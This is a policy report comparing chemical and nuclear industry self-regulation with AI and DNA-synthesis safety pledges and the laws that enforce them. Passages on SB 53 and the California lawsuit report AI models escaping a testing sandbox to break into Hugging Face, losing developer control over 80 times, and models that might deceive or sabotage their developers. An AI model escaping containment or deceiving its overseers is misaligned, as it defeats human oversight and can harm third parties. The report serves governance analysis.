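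Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how 92 accidents affected the share prices of other chemical firms. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible after Responsible Care began.

The improvement came because accidents at member firms no longer damaged other firms as much. Barnett and King think plant tours, outreach to neighbours and quick joint communication after an accident reassured people. Firms outside the programme benefited as much as members, without having to follow its codes. The industry had repaired its reputation even though members were not cutting pollution any faster than other companies.

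### How nuclear companies inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry reasoned that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO's founding chairman later said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," and Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on INPO from that remark.

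The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people: a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were borrowed from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing the report. They watched staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed the plant starting up or shutting down.

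INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. Between 10% and 15% of sites got a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with the top grade.

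Bad grades also made insurance more expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer charged well-rated sites less. The insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance, and no company had tried to leave. INPO also met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close, and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

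INPO was expensive to run. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. It paid industry salaries, which helped it hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran and co-owned with three other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the case in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

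- **December 1984:** INPO finds clear evidence of declining performance and tells the chief executive.
- **December 1985:** It inspects again, earlier than planned, and gives the plant a 5. Pate writes that standards are "unacceptably low".
- **October 1986:** A further inspection finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4.
- **31 March 1987:** The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.
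- **August 1987:** The company submits a recovery plan. Pate tells the board committee that management's basic approach has not changed.
- **September 1987:** INPO gives the plant another 5.
- **January 1988:** Pate sends the letter, with recommendations for changes in the company.

At least one person interviewed by the company described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights. When inspectors presented their findings that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising these problems when the company had just reorganised.

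Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The National Commission, drawing on Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, treats this as the moment the industry learned that INPO had real power. The NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to that time (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

Peer pressure was less effective before the shutdown. INPO's inspectors found the problem early and INPO warned the company for 27 months, but the plant kept running for more than a year after its first rating of 5, until the NRC ordered it to close. (The National Commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but evidently it did not then.) The commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, whereas Pate's letter attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators and shows that the NRC had itself criticised the plant's management. INPO had more influence once the plant was closed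 and the company needed permission to reopen it.

### Secret grades

INPO shows a site's results only to chief executives and site managers, and removes the plant's name when it shares lessons with the rest of the industry. People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 therefore could not have known that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade. INPO eventually asked for Pate's letter in the Peach Bottom case to be made public because the problems were so serious.

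Secrecy probably helps people be honest during inspections. Staff may admit more to a visiting engineer if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and executives may accept harsher grades. But the public then has to trust INPO, which the industry pays for. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether this funding compromises INPO's impartiality, and has faulted INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

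The arrangement is easier to defend if a strong regulator sees the serious findings. Critics doubted that the NRC was strong enough. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

INPO's effect is also hard to measure. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much less frequent over its first three decades, and the National Commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. But regulation and technology also changed in those years, and every nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore of a weaker kind than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though INPO had far stronger means of enforcement.

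### Which conditions hold for AI and DNA companies

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies | DNA synthesis companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Bad grades in front of peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | None known from peers | The IGSC can refuse an applicant; no known expulsions |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with peer reviews from 1996 | About 20 people every two years | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, on agreed terms | A test on admission; no known retest |
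| Shared fate after an accident | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured |
| A regulator in reserve | Enforced pollution and safety laws, but not the code | Could close a plant | Partial; the European Commission can demand safety information | Weak for screening; leading companies want a law |

Responsible Care's members had a strong sense of shared fate, but the program did not reduce their pollution, so shared fate is not enough. It may even lead companies to work on their industry's image, because they all share it. Sanctions and inspections matter more, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that they work best when a regulator backs them.

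DNA suppliers have reason to fear a scandal that would hurt them all, but most of them are outside the consortium and compete with its members. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a nuclear company lost little by helping another improve.

AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely and would hardly let a rival's engineers watch their most advanced training runs. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem because they do not build competing models. Their work is still small by nuclear standards. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, while a team of 20 spending five weeks on an INPO inspection would put in 100.

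### Proposals for AI and the Frontier Model Forum

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a form of peer discipline for AI. If a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only once they have adequate safety measures. The paper considers four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. The version with a shared auditor is the closest to INPO. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement to pause could violate competition law, which also limited sanctions under Responsible Care.

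A shared pause would remove one reason for breaking a promise to stop, since a company that paused would not fall behind the others in the scheme. It could still fall behind developers outside the scheme. INPO did not have this problem because nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence, and the insurer expected every licence holder to belong. When the National Commission considered a similar body for the oil industry, it noted that the government could make membership a condition of drilling. Governments could do the same for AI if they required a licence to train or release the most capable models.

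The existing industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and helps members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It does not appear to inspect or grade its members, and there is no public record of it disciplining one. Each member writes its own safety framework, whereas Responsible Care at least required companies to adopt a common code.

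Forum members have better records on the White House and Seoul commitments than other signatories, so the Forum does not seem to attract poor performers the way Responsible Care did. However, nobody has separated the effect of membership from the effect of which companies choose to join. After the Hugging Face break-in, a body like INPO would have sent inspectors from outside OpenAI to examine the company's containment, and would have told a regulator if the repairs were inadequate. There is no public sign that the Forum did either.

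## When a pledge gains legal force

INPO could warn Peach Bottom's owners, but closing the plant required a federal regulator. AI companies' promises had no such backing in 2023. Since then, governments have attached penalties to some of these promises by passing laws, backing a voluntary code with a law, and treating a false assurance as consumer deception. The US government also tried requiring promises on DNA screening as a condition of research funding.

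| Source of legal force | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None yet |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Demands for information |
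| US consumer protection law | Long established | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per breach of it | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Long established | Mainly the Attorney General | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| US framework for buying synthetic DNA | April 2025 | Agencies that fund research | Loss of funding | Officials told to replace it in May 2025 |

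### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

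The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only internally. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify when a company must stop. The company chooses its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

The Act's reporting rules are more specific than the voluntary pledges. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this rule, Google could not have avoided the deadline by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" if the model was above the computing threshold.

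The definition also matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners used for several weeks before the system card came out in April 2026. If that model was above the threshold and the partners were mainly using it rather than evaluating it, the report was probably late under the Act. There is no public sign that the Attorney General has raised this.

Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report a violation directly to the Attorney General, and the company is not allowed to retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. These rules could make violations considerably more likely to be detected.

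The $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the Act does not require an outside audit.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, defend this light approach. They argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle on detailed rules now, and that SB 53 will produce evidence for better ones. They also say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

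### Two allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first case, which concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released it in February 2026, and it was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that it had not added them.

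OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and had clarified this in the report published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and staff judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that independence, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

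This dispute resembles the one over bug bounties under the White House commitments, except that a court could now settle it. SB 53 protects companies that make a false statement reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI might therefore not be protected even if it honestly misread its own rule. The company's position is also weaker because the clarification came with the release instead of before it.

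The second allegation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

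OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the system cards, it assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, and it says the newer document explains how its practices meet the regulations. That may be a fair defence for hacking and weapons, which both documents cover. It is weaker for loss of control, for which the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment, and for manipulation, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from that framework in 2025.

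If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it still had to summarise the results in its transparency reports. If it assigned none, it does not seem to have followed its framework. On the public evidence, OpenAI appears to have broken the promise for at least two of the four areas. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

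The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when asked about the first allegation. It has announced no action under SB 53 on either allegation.

### The hack that nobody had to report

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require the company to tell the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the Act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage.

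One further category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Act excludes only tests designed to bring out such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, saying the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, but it would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and not just got past its controls.

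That July, state senator Scott Wiener told KQED that the Act, which he wrote, was still strong. By September, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. It wanted California to require companies to take security measures and monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI was already paying for such measures. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to afford to comply, but might still be necessary.

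### Why a company may promise less

A precise promise is easier to enforce, so a legal duty to keep promises gives a company a reason to write vaguer ones. SB 53 does little to prevent this. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and the text seems to let it change a rule first and explain why afterwards.

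The invented company from the first section would lose $100 million if caught breaking its promise. A $1 million fine would raise that loss to $101 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of a quiet breach would rise from $5 million to $5.05 million, too little to change the company's decision. Subpoenas and whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection enough to deter a quiet breach, but the company could still revise the promise for less than it would cost to keep it.

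Fines may also discourage companies from disclosing their lapses. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily published four lapses in following its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that published a similar list about its legally required framework today could give the Attorney General evidence for four fines.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the voluntary policy describes what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires. Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic publish ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but readers may mistake a promise in the better-known voluntary policy for a legal obligation.

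A court may not accept the separation between the Responsible Scaling Policy and the framework that SB 53 requires. The Act defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that description. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### What New York took out

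New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

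| Subject | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Every year, by a third party, with a redacted report published | None |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Employees who report problems | Protected from retaliation | No dedicated protection |
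| Report when a model comes out | Not required | Required |

The first two rows list the most important losses. The annual audit would have been the first regular compliance audit that any American law required of frontier developers, and the ban would have applied regardless of what a company had written in its own framework. Without them, New York, like California, mostly enforces promises that companies draft themselves.

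New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules, so officials would not have to wait for a new law to close a gap like the one the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet binding duties. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the code, or in some other way. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

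The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is still subject to the Act, but it gave up an agreed way to show compliance.

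The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026 and used its new enforcement powers that month to demand safety information. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments made under the code, which gives companies some reason to sign it.

The code may also have shaped what OpenAI promised in California. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the code requires its signatories to assess. If OpenAI wrote one document for both places, it could now be fined in California for breaking a promise it made to comply with the European code.

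### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer protection law also covers promises made outside any safety framework, such as those in blog posts and advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

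A subpoena does not establish that either company deceived anyone. To show deception, the FTC would generally have to prove that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. A specific claim about a chatbot's safeguards could meet that test, but a clause about pausing a future training run might not, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

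The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and impose heavy penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges of breaking privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. An AI company may therefore face a larger financial risk from violating an order than from the original deception.

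California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

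OpenAI responded that the suit appears to "single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). It said it takes misalignment seriously and will continue to work with the Attorney General. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether its public assurances were true.

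The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Those older laws may suit the case better because Bonta can ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, and the fines could be much larger than under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, but California courts can count a violation for each person misled. If a company misled 100,000 customers, the maximum fine would be $250 million, though a judge could set it far lower.

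In June, Florida's Attorney General also used consumer law, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT. The complaint relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and mainly concerns harm to users, including suicides. Neither state has yet proved its case. If they succeed, companies will have reason to make their safety claims accurate, and perhaps to make fewer of them.

### Conditions on money for DNA screening

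The US government can require more of researchers it funds than of companies it does not. In 2024 the White House science office published a *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they screened their orders and customers. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Under the framework, a supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would lose those researchers as customers.

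Nine days later, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It called for verifiable screening and allowed agencies to cut off a violator's life science funding for up to five years. Verification might have corrected the framework's main weakness, its reliance on suppliers' own declarations. But the deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without a new version, so researchers and suppliers were left with a condition whose details the government had said it would change.

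Even a strict new version would not apply to private buyers, and the MIT test purchases suggest that a supplier risks little when no law covers an order. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make screening mandatory. The leading suppliers' letter to Congress that June shows they wanted such a requirement.

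Britain published its own screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen orders for sequences of concern and check their customers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the act can become law. A binding European rule would also affect the many American suppliers that sell there.

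### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In June 2026, a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This was the year's most abrupt use of legal force against an AI company, and it did not depend on a broken promise. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

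Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face something close to a licensing requirement in practice. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) calls the Anthropic episode a "federal suspension".

Nineteen days without its best models probably cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's maximum fine. A developer that saw this has good reason to cooperate with testing it is formally free to refuse. But outsiders cannot tell what a company must do to satisfy the government, or whether officials treat companies equally. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Such pressure may get models tested, but the public cannot check the results or hold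 anyone to a standard.

### The argument over binding rules

Anthropic's history is a good argument for law. The company dropped its general promise to pause because careful developers might stop while careless ones continued. A law that bound all of them would remove that excuse, at least among the developers it covered. DNA suppliers that screen orders have a similar problem when they lose business to companies that don't.

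Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause. The rules would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

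David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies are asking for rules that suit them and keep out competitors. It has some merit, because Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices and would find that requirement easier to meet than a company starting from nothing. OpenAI made a related point in 2025 when it opposed state rules, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often cannot.

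The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. A government power to block training is more worrying, because officials could use it to favour one company over another. That power would need published criteria and a right of appeal, and neither is evident in the 2026 testing framework.

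A better argument for voluntary commitments is that they can keep up with a fast-changing field. Anthropic could revise its policy several times a year as it learned which tests worked, while a legislature may leave a bad definition in place for years. California has planned for this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions each year, starting by January 2027. A threshold based on computing power is especially likely to go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less.

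But companies have also used this flexibility to remove promises that had become inconvenient. A law could let experts choose the tests and still set the duties least likely to become outdated, such as undergoing an annual compliance audit and reporting any escape from containment. New York's original Act required the annual audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement before it had been tried.

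Federal action could also undo state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a comprehensive federal bill, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November 2026.
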